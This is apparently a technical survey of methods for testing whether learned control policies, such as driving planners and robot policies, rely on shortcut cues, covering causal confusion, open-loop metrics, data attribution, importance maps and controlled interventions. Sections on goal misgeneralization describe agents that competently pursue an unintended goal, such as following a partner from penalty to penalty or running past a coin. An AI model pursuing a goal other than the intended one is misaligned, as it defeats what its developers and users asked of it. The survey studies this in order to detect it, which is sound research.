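# Testing learned control policies for reliance on shortcuts when the causal structure is unknown

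## What it means for a control policy to rely on a shortcut

A control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations, such as camera images, to actions, such as steering and braking. A policy relies on a shortcut when its actions depend on an input feature that accompanied the right action during training but does not determine what the right action is. The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a car that learns to brake when its own brake light is on. The paper describes two hypothetical networks with the same architecture, both trained to imitate a human driver. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as someone presses the brake. Network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data well, but only B drives well on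 the road. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, so it uses an effect of braking as if it were the cause.

### The vocabulary

Behavioural cloning, the method in this example, is a form of supervised learning in which training adjusts the network until its outputs match the driver's recorded actions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a driver's recorded actions. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, for example for making progress without collisions, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Both methods can produce shortcuts because they favour whatever input features improve performance during training.

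A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. In the car example, one arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's braking and another from the braking to the light a moment later, but no arrow runs from the light to the braking.

The light still predicts the braking because of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. For de Haan and colleagues, the confounder is the previous moment, meaning the earlier scene and action. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago explains both why the light is on now and why the driver is still braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the case with the road hazard as the common cause. Recordings normally contain the previous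 moment but may not contain the hazard, a difference that becomes important below.

An intervention sets a variable directly, and the notation do(X = x) distinguishes this from observing that X equals x. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, the driver still reacts to the road, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's ordinary rate of braking. Network A would brake in the same car because the light is on.

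### Reliance and relevance

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, split an observation into a core feature u, which matters to the task, and a shortcut feature v, which does not. The intended policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

so that once u is known, v makes no difference to the probabilities of the actions a. A shortcut policy violates the equation. Tong and colleagues measure the violation by the conditional mutual information I(a; v | u), which is zero when the equation holds and positive when it fails. They also name two conditions that invite shortcuts: u and v are correlated in the training data, and v is easier for the network to extract than u.

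A robot task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) fits this scheme. The robot must pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. The stacked book is u, and the white background that accompanied the horizontal pulls in the demonstrations is v. When the experimenters put a stacked book in front of a white background, the policy often still pulled horizontally, and the upper book fell.

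The mutual-information measure cannot detect a shortcut when u determines v. If every training image without a stacked book has a white background and every image with one has a dark background, then I(a; v | u) is zero on those images for any policy, even one that looks only at the background. The equation is useful only as a claim about what the policy would do if someone changed v and left u alone, including in combinations that never occurred in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) includes such combinations in its definition. It studies vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map images and a written instruction to robot actions. Training pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B, and the test swaps the cues. The intended policy follows the instruction, and a shortcut policy follows the cue.

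Two different properties are involved here. *Reliance* is how much the policy's action changes when someone changes a cue and holds everything else fixed. It belongs to the policy, and an experimenter who knows nothing about driving could measure it. *Relevance* is whether changing the cue changes the correct action. It belongs to the task, and no amount of experimenting on the policy will reveal it. A shortcut is a cue with reliance and no relevance:

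| | Relevant: the right action changes with the cue | Irrelevant: the right action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance: the policy's action changes** | Intended use (the car brakes for a pedestrian) | Shortcut (the car brakes for its own brake light) |
| **No reliance: the policy's action stays the same** | Blind spot (the car drives on when a pedestrian steps out) | Correctly ignored (the colour of the dashboard) |

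Network A has two of these faults, the shortcut and the blind spot. Covering the light after training would remove the shortcut, but then nothing would make the car brake.

Even a familiar cue's relevance can be hard to judge. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a policy often needs its own previous action to keep its motion smooth, even though that action looks like the same kind of cue as the brake light. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead define shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that score well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a network can tell stars from moons by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position in the image, and ordinary test data cannot separate the three rules.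 They write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They also pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls but were in fact smelling the paint. Smell worked for the rats, and was a shortcut only because the experimenters were studying colour vision.

### What an unknown causal structure leaves open

The tester may not know which variables are parents (direct causes) of the expert's action. Each of n variables may or may not be a parent, so there are 2^n candidate graphs, which is 1,024 for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty. In reinforcement learning, the tester may also not know which features the reward actually depends on.

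Some of the variables may also be missing from the data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an ant-shaped robot in a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. An unrecorded wind disturbs both the compass and the expert's movements. A cloned policy may learn to turn right when the compass points east, and then turn into walls once the wind changes. Given the causal graph, the paper's method drops the compass and keeps position, joint angles and velocities. Without the graph, keeping the compass would seem sensible, because it carries information about the heading, which the imitator can't observe directly.

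Images add a further difficulty because a camera produces pixels, not a list of variables. A second network can compress the image into fewer numbers, but each number may mix a cause with a nuisance. De Haan and colleagues note that searching over subsets then no longer finds the causes. The compressed form can also be far too large to try every graph. The system in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) encodes each image as a 512 × 15 × 20 array, or 153,600 numbers.

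The recordings alone may not reveal the causal graph, as *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the recordings contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings then chooses a box without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice like the expert's recorded choices, it predicts the prize with certainty (P(prize | a) = 1). The correct probability is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, because the choice was blind. If choosing a box instead caused the prize to be in it, the recordings would be identical, but certainty would be correct. The right prediction therefore depends on which graph is true.

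### Why control is harder than classification

A control policy's earlier actions affect what it later observes, whereas an image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass will therefore keep scoring well while the photographs come from the same source. In recordings of a human driver, the brake light is on because the driver saw something and braked, but when the policy is driving, the light is on because the policy braked.

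In an invented recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once, for 50 frames, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" differs from the driver's braking on only two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its accuracy is 99.8%. But on the road the same rule never brakes, because nothing switches the light on. If something does switch it on, the car never stops braking. Spencer and colleagues report that this second fault, in which braking sustains itself after one mistake, recurs in research on self-driving cars.

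Errors can also accumulate without any misleading cue. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert visited, and mistakes don't affect later inputs, a run of T steps contains about Tε mistakes on average. But one mistake can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, and every step after that may go wrong too. The chance of at least one mistake is at most about Tε, and the first can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the worst-case average is of order T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, that is about 100 mistakes per run instead of 0.1. Spencer and colleagues cite earlier proofs of this bound, and proofs that it falls back to order Tε if an expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

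The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on demonstrations can have error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances. Ways to avoid this include using policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations. When errors do accumulate, they can carry a policy into states where a cue no longer goes with the right action, so weak reliance on that cue may become harmful even if it was harmless on the expert's path.

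Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this "causal". Spencer and colleagues object that the confounder identified by de Haan and colleagues, the previous state and action, is fully observed. They argue that plain behavioural cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every combination, so the failure comes from limited data or a network that cannot represent that policy. They agree that an unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. The objection seems right about the formal definition, but data covering every combination is hard to collect. Recordings from a car whose light is wired to its pedal contain almost no frames in which the light and pedal don't match. The dispute changes little for a tester, since on either account network A responds to the light and should not.

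### Incompetence and wrong goals

A policy that fails in new conditions may be bad at the task, and its success rate alone would not distinguish this from reliance on a shortcut. Tagor and colleagues gave a cloned policy the correct variables, without the misleading compass, and it still drifted off course. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one, and 30.8% in a maze that took a humanoid robot more than 1,000 steps. The humanoid has a different body, so length is not the only thing that changed.

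Gerigk and colleagues therefore count a separate *shortcut rate*, the share of swapped-cue trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue indicates. A trial in which the robot attempts neither task counts as a failure but not as a shortcut. The bookshelf policy succeeded in 44% of trials, but this figure does not show how many of the failures the white background caused. In that experiment, a method that trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book, which is the relevant feature. This is unsurprising because the background stayed white throughout the evaluation and so could not distinguish failures from successes.

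A policy can also fail while remaining competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to pursue a different reward from the intended one. The paper's best-known case is a game agent that runs past the coin it was trained to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed both incompetently and competently. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully and followed the partner from penalty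 to penalty, although it could observe the penalties. Acting at random would usually have scored about 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training.

Shortcut reliance concerns which inputs change the action, while goal misgeneralization concerns what a whole run of actions achieves. The sphere agent has both problems. The car that waits for its own brake light relies on a shortcut but is hardly pursuing a wrong goal competently. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and when the proportions were reversed, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Removing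 a key from a training maze would change the agent's route, and it should, because the agent needs keys to open chests, so the same response is a fault only where there are keys to spare.

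## What test scores, training data and attention maps can show

Before running new experiments on a policy, a tester usually has its scores on test data, the recordings it learned from, and the network itself. These are easy to examine and can point to a shortcut, but a direct test of reliance requires changing one cue while everything else stays fixed. Test scores and correlations in the training data don't come from such a change, so they are only indirect evidence of reliance. The same is largely true of maps of the image regions that affect the network's output.

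### Scores on held-out recordings

Driving researchers had noticed before 2019 that cloned policies often drove worse when they could see the recent past. De Haan and colleagues were the first to attribute this to causal confusion and reproduce it under controlled conditions. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they cloned an expert twice, with the same network design and demonstrations. In the "confounded" version, the policy could also see the expert's previous action, as an extra number in its input or, in the Atari games, as a small digit on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit.

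Experts in these tasks tend to repeat their actions from one step to the next, so the previous action predicts the current one well. All the policies had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies' rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had both lower validation loss and lower reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have meant picking the worse player.

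The two versions differed only in whether the previous action was visible, so its visibility must have caused the drop in reward. A tester with only the confounded policy could not have made this comparison. They would have seen an excellent validation loss and had no reason to train a second policy without the digit.

Wang and colleagues' results in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show the same pattern. Two policies with identical architectures drove from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures prediction error on held-out recordings, so lower is better.

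| | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove worse. The distance column is the clearest evidence of the worse driving, because the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap. Past positions also reveal the car's speed, which a driver needs, and the table cannot show which part of the history made the driving worse.

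Correlations in the recordings don't separate causes from other cues either. In the confounded MountainCar data, de Haan and colleagues measured the mutual information between each input and the expert's action. The two true causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action fell between the two at 0.654. A refined measure counts only the information each input adds once the whole previous moment (state and action) is known. On this measure, the causes scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the previous action 0.027. The previous action is part of the previous moment, so its true score must be zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. The measure can't distinguish the real causes from that error, because the car's current state follows from the previous moment by fixed rules and adds no information.

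### Displacement error in driving

Much research on self-driving cars scores planners in a way that has the same weakness. In an open-loop evaluation on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded human driving, the planner receives data from a recorded moment and predicts the car's position over the next three seconds. The usual score, L2 error, is the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the points one, two and three seconds ahead. The planner never drives the car, so its mistakes don't affect its later inputs.

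*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that used no camera or laser input, only the car's own data, such as its velocity and past trajectory. It performed about as well as planners that used cameras or lasers, and reduced the average L2 error by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version without the past trajectory, which was removed because a human driver produced it and it may leak the answer. This version, Ego-MLP, used only the driving command (left, right or straight on) and the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, together called the ego status. Its error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two well-known planners that combine cameras with ego status.

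The data are part of the explanation. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where holding the current speed and direction is usually enough. A rule that always continues straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 m, lower than that of VAD (1.25 m) or UniAD (1.03 m) when those planners had no access to the ego status.

The choice of metric also affects which planner ranks higher. Li and colleagues added a "curb collision rate", which measures how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's rate was 2.93%, against 2.47% for VAD. Training another planner to recognise the map raised its L2 error from 0.55 m to 0.96 m but cut its curb collision rate from 4.26% to 2.60%, so ranking by L2 error would favour the version without map training. On turns, which make up about 13% of the evaluation scenes, map training also reduced collisions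 with other road users.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several structural reasons why open-loop scores differ from scores in closed-loop tests, where the planner controls a car, usually in a simulator. Open-loop tests use only situations that the human expert reached. They often penalise a safe path because the expert chose another, and other road users do not react to the planner. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator.

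*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) measured the disagreement by comparing eight methods' open-loop scores on the NAVSIM benchmark with their closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive. Displacement error had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with driving score (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). A composite NAVSIM score that includes safety and progress had a strong correlation (ρ = 0.90, p = 0.002), although it ranked some methods differently than the driving score did. Eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation for displacement error, but the results don't support using it as a substitute for closed-loop tests. Among the components of the composite score, progress along the route had the strongest correlation with driving score (ρ = 0.83). Collision avoidance had a weaker one (ρ = 0.45) because most of the methods already scored near the maximum.

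A test score that agreed better with closed-loop driving would still not identify the cues a planner uses. A closed-loop score measures how well the planner drives in the simulated towns, so a shortcut that works throughout those towns won't lower it.

### Baselines with an input removed

Ego-MLP is a single-modality baseline, an agent that has to do the task without one kind of input. Such baselines are also useful in navigation, where an agent receives camera images and written directions. A tester can train one agent without the images and another without the directions, and compare each with an agent trained on both.

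Suppose the full agent completes 65 of 100 routes and the agent without images completes 60. At least 60 of the routes can be completed without images, perhaps because most routes run down long corridors. So the benchmark permits a shortcut, but the full agent doesn't necessarily take it. It might use its camera on every route and fail on some for another reason.

A low score for the blind agent would not show that the full agent avoids shortcuts either. An agent that finds its goal by the colour of the floor needs its camera as much as one that recognises the goal. Removing the images takes away both cues, so this kind of baseline can only reveal shortcuts that work without an entire modality.

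To find out what a particular policy uses, the tester has to change the input of that policy after training. Li and colleagues did this with VAD:

| Input to VAD | L2 error | Collisions | Curb collisions | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
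| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its L2 error rose by only 9 cm. Blank images are unlike anything in training, so a large change in the output might have meant only that the input was unfamiliar. A small change is harder to explain that way. However, the 9 cm is an average over mostly straight driving, and both collision rates rose by at least half, so VAD did make some use of its cameras.

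Whether VAD's sensitivity to speed is a fault depends on what a velocity input of zero represents. Li and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a safety risk. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) also reports that VAD's error rose by over 800% when the velocity input was zero, and presents a planner whose performance fell much less. If the zero represents a stationary car, the planned path should differ from that of a car moving at 50 km/h, and VAD did predict an almost stationary path, which is also why its curb collisions fell. If it represents a broken sensor in a moving car, the planner should have detected that the reading conflicted with the images. The blank-image result is better evidence of a blind spot, because the car's own speed cannot show whether a pedestrian is present.

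### When the scene gives away the instruction

For robots that follow written instructions, the training data alone can show how little a policy might gain by reading the instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction, which can often be guessed from the scene. If a drawer fills the view, for example, the instruction is probably about the drawer.

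Let v be the image, l the instruction and a the demonstrated action. The entropy H(l | v) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the instruction once the image is known. The conditional mutual information I(a; l | v) is the amount the instruction tells about the action beyond what the image already tells. It has two equivalent forms:

I(a; l | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a).

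The entropy of an instruction cannot be negative, so the second form gives the bound

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v).

The lowest average training loss a policy can reach is H(a | v) if it sees only the image and H(a | v, l) if it also reads the instruction. The best policy that ignores the instruction therefore has an average training loss at most H(l | v) higher than the best policy that reads it.

Take a kitchen scene with a closed drawer and a mug. In 98 of 100 demonstrations the instruction is "open the drawer" and in the other two it is "pick up the mug". The scene looks the same each time, and the instruction settles whether the robot reaches left or right. Then

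H(l | v) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits.

A policy that ignores the instruction can get within 0.14 bits of a perfect loss. If it always opens the drawer, it will be right in 98% of cases, but in only 50% on a test that gives the two instructions equally often. If the training data had been balanced in the same way, H(l | v) would have been 1 bit and ignoring the instruction would have raised the loss about seven times as much.

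Balancing the instructions may not be enough, because the robot's own movement also reveals them. Suppose each demonstration has 100 frames and the two instructions are equally common. The instruction can't be inferred from the first ten frames, but after that the arm is visibly heading for the drawer or the mug. The average of H(l | v) over all frames is then only 0.1 bits. The instruction matters only in those first ten frames, which determine the outcome but contribute little to the training loss.

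The bound does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the shortcut causes training to end in a policy that ignores language. In the kitchen example, the policy that uses the instruction still has the lower loss. Whether training produces it depends on the network, its starting point and the length of training. The best policy that uses the instruction and the best one that ignores it have equal loss only when I(a; l | v) is exactly zero, as when the image determines the instruction or the instructions are paraphrases that call for the same action. In that case, no score on data of the same kind can distinguish the two policies.

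Before training any policy, a tester can estimate the bound by training a classifier to guess the instruction from the image. The classifier's expected loss on new data, in bits, cannot be lower than H(l | v), so a low loss means that the instructions add little information beyond what the image gives. A high loss is inconclusive, because the classifier may be poor.

Results for some current policies are consistent with this argument. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that either swaps the positions of objects or changes the object named in the instruction. Two VLA policies, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in 0% of trials under both changes in all four groups of tasks. A later policy, π0.5, reached 38% in one group when objects had moved but never exceeded 1% when the instruction named a different object. Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the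 0% success rates to visual shortcuts, which is plausible, but confirming it would require a count like Gerigk and colleagues' shortcut rate.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Data attribution is used to find which training examples made a policy's behavior more likely. The direct method is to delete one demonstration, retrain the policy and compare the results, but this is too slow to repeat for every demonstration. An influence function estimates the effect of the deletion without retraining. It uses the gradients of the training loss to calculate how the trained network would change if one example were given slightly more weight.

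In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) extend this from single predictions to whole robot runs. They let the policy attempt the task and score each run R = +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how giving each demonstration step more weight in training would change the probability of each action in a run. For each demonstration, they add up these influences over each run, multiply by R, and average over the runs. A demonstration that encouraged actions in failed runs gets a low value, and they remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations before retraining.

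One of their tests is the bookshelf task from the previous section, in which the robot should pull a book out vertically if another book lies on top of it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls, but each kind occurred more often with one background colour. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against white, the background more common with horizontal pulls. Its failures traced mainly to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white. The method then filtered out half of the demonstrations, which left a more balanced set, and a policy retrained on that set succeeded in 84% of trials.

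The increase from 11 successes to 21 is unlikely to be chance, and it does not depend on the accuracy of the influence estimate, because Agia and colleagues retrained the policy. It shows that the balance of the training data caused many of the failures. It is weaker evidence that the new policy ignores the background, because the background was white in every trial and a policy that had only become more likely to pull vertically might also have improved. Trials with a stacked book in front of each background would have shown whether the policy still relied on the background.

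Attribution identifies demonstrations, but a person still has to notice what they have in common. The filtered demonstrations shared a white background and a horizontal pull, which were easy to spot because the experimenters had arranged them. In ordinary recordings, the demonstrations might also share a camera angle or an operator.

The method can also reveal a shortcut only if the tester runs trials in which the shortcut gives the wrong action. If every trial with a white background had lacked a stacked book, the horizontal pulls would have succeeded and their demonstrations would have ranked as helpful. The ranking also depends on the number of trials. In the paper's simulated tasks, it settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one.

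Even so, using the outcomes of runs worked better than judging the demonstrations alone. A rival method that scores demonstrations without running the policy ranked the horizontal pulls higher because they varied less, and it produced almost no improvement. In a different task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle after the experimenters had secretly changed the bin's weight distribution. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Agia and colleagues traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and raised success to at least 84%. This task involved no misleading visual cue, so a successful repair by data attribution does not by itself prove that a policy relied on a visual shortcut.

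### Importance maps

An importance map colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others cover small patches of the image and record how the output changes. An attention map instead shows the weights a network gives to different parts of its input when combining them. Both are popular because they seem to show which parts of the input the network relies on.

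Importance maps can be misleading. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes Pong agents that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and that missed the ball once the opponent stopped moving after its shot. The importance maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would need to watch the same three objects, so an observer would probably conclude that the agents track the ball and aim it past the opponent.

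A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent moves its paddle towards the height

0.8 × (opponent's height) + 0.2 × (ball's height).

All three objects affect the agent's movement, so all three appear on the map. As long as the opponent stays level with the ball, the rule has the same result as following the ball. If the opponent stops at height 20 while the ball arrives at 70, the agent moves to 30 and misses. The map correctly shows that the ball matters, but not how the agent combines the positions of the ball and the opponent or what happens when they differ.

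A map is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as an explanation. In Pong, the map included the opponent's paddle, which was the shortcut, and two objects that the agent ought to use, but nothing on it distinguished the shortcut from the other two. Delfosse and colleagues argue that detecting this kind of fault requires changing the game.

Maps of a network's internal activity have similar limits. Li and colleagues compared versions of their own planner with and without ego status. The version without it was most active for the area ahead of the car, while the version with it was active close around the car and often behind it. They infer that the version with ego status learned almost nothing useful from its cameras. Their inference agrees with the blank-image experiment on VAD, but the experiment is better evidence because activity in an odd place may still affect the steering.

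### Probes and changes to internal states

A probe is a small model trained to read a feature, such as the location of a goal, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the policy may not use it. For example, VAD's detection module could find other vehicles from the camera features, with a score of 45.5, but destroying that ability barely changed the average planned path. The module was part of the network during training, so it is not strictly a probe, but the same reasoning applies.

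To test whether a policy uses a piece of information, a tester changes the internal state that represents it and checks whether the actions change. For example, a small policy might have two internal numbers, g for the side the goal is on and c for the colour of the floor, each either +1 or −1. The policy turns right when c is positive and ignores g. A probe can read g perfectly, but if a tester changes g from +1 to −1 and leaves c at +1, the policy still turns right, so it does not use the location of the goal.

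This test can go wrong when g and c are always equal in the training data. A probe for the goal might then rely on both equally, because (g + c)/2 is always right. A tester using this probe to decide what to change would shift both numbers, from (+1, +1) to (−1, −1). The policy would turn left, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it follows the goal. To avoid this, the tester has to train the probe on examples in which the goal and the colour disagree.

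Randomly changing the internal state is less informative, particularly in recurrent policies, which carry a memory (the hidden state) from step to step. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on mazes and simple video games and let them repeat the same task while keeping their memory. The hidden state settled into a repeating cycle, and when the researchers disturbed it, it briefly left the cycle and then returned. They also ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance. The difference shrank in trained policies and grew in untrained ones.

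These experiments measure stability. The paper also finds that policies that behave similarly have cycles of similar shape, but that is a correlation, like a probe's success. A random disturbance that soon fades may barely change the actions even if the policy depends on what its memory holds. To test whether the policy uses a remembered fact, a tester would have to replace it, for instance by changing "the goal is on the right" to "the goal is on the left", and hold the change long enough for the policy to act. If the policy then turned left, and an equally large but unrelated change to its memory had no such effect, the tester would have good evidence that the memory of the goal guides the policy's movement.

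## Controlled experiments on a chosen cue

Controlled experiments, in which the tester changes only one feature of the policy's surroundings, are the most direct way to measure reliance. Their main limitation is that the tester has to choose the feature in advance.

### Two agents in a T-maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the method in a small simulated T-shaped maze. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where one type of floor always came with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

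In A's training mazes, both agents almost always reach the pill. To find out what guided them, the researchers picked one of these mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and recorded which way the agent turned. They also ran the experiment with the floor as the feature they changed. Their estimates come from 1,000 runs:

| Probability that the agent | Agent A | Agent B |
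|---|---|---|
| goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| goes left when the researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| goes right when the researchers put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| goes left when the researchers lay the "left" floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| goes right when the researchers lay the "right" floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

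The "left" floor here is the one paired with a left-hand pill in A's training. This floor is sand in the paper's description of the training, but A goes left on grass in the results, so one of the two probably has the labels reversed. This doesn't affect the size of the effect.

A and B looked almost identical when the researchers only observed them. After the researchers moved the pill, A reached it only about half the time, while B still reached it almost every time. The floor almost completely determined A's choice but had no visible effect on B, which went left in about half of the runs because the pill was on the left in about half of them.

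The gap between 0.996 and 0.536 comes from the difference between observing and intervening. Let R be the side the pill is on, F the floor, and T the arm where the agent ends up. Then

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) P(F = f | R = left),

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) P(F = f).

Statisticians call the second equation the adjustment formula. It differs from the first only in the weight it gives to each floor. In A's training mazes, a left-hand pill always comes with the left floor, so the first equation gives that floor a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The second equation weights each floor by how often it occurs overall, about half the time here. An agent that always follows the floor goes left with probability 1 on the left floor and 0 on the right floor. For this agent, the first equation gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and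 the second gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

To use the adjustment formula, the tester has to know what the agent does when the pill is on the left but the maze has the right-hand floor. That combination never occurs in A's training mazes, so the tester can't learn this by watching the agent there. The formula also assumes that the floor is the only other feature correlated with the pill's position. If the lighting were also correlated with it, the formula would have to include the lighting. Moving the pill at random avoids this assumption because it breaks the link between the pill's position and every other feature.

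The result also depends on the mix of floors in the test. A's two figures, 0.536 and 0.473, add up to about 1, as they would if A always followed the floor and the left floor appeared in roughly 53% of runs. If 90% of the test mazes had the left floor, the same agent would find a left-hand pill about 90% of the time and might look competent. Reporting results separately for each combination of pill and floor avoids this problem.

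The researchers could move the pill without a theory of what A was following instead, because they only had to know that the agent should go to the pill. The result showed that A did not follow the pill. Only the second experiment showed that A followed the floor, and the researchers knew to test the floor because they had built in the correlation themselves. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the misleading feature "can be a much harder task" than discovering that there is one.

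### Baselines for success rates

An agent that ignores the pill in a T-maze will still find it half the time. In a more complicated environment, the tester has to measure how often a policy succeeds by accident. One such environment is the game CoinRun, in which an agent runs past the coin it should collect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on automatically generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent starts on the left, and in training the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. At test time, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

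Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent can pick them up without looking for them. Without the baseline, the trained agent's score would suggest that it looked for the coin with moderate success.

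Sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points for each figure, so the gap of 3.63 points is not due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which is plausible. However, the comparison can't confirm this because the random agent lacks all the trained agent's skills, including any ability to look for coins.

A better baseline is the same agent in the same kind of level with an invisible coin, since then only the sight of the coin differs. Shah and colleagues ran this comparison in their replication and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin may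 therefore have influenced those agents slightly. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, which could explain the disagreement.

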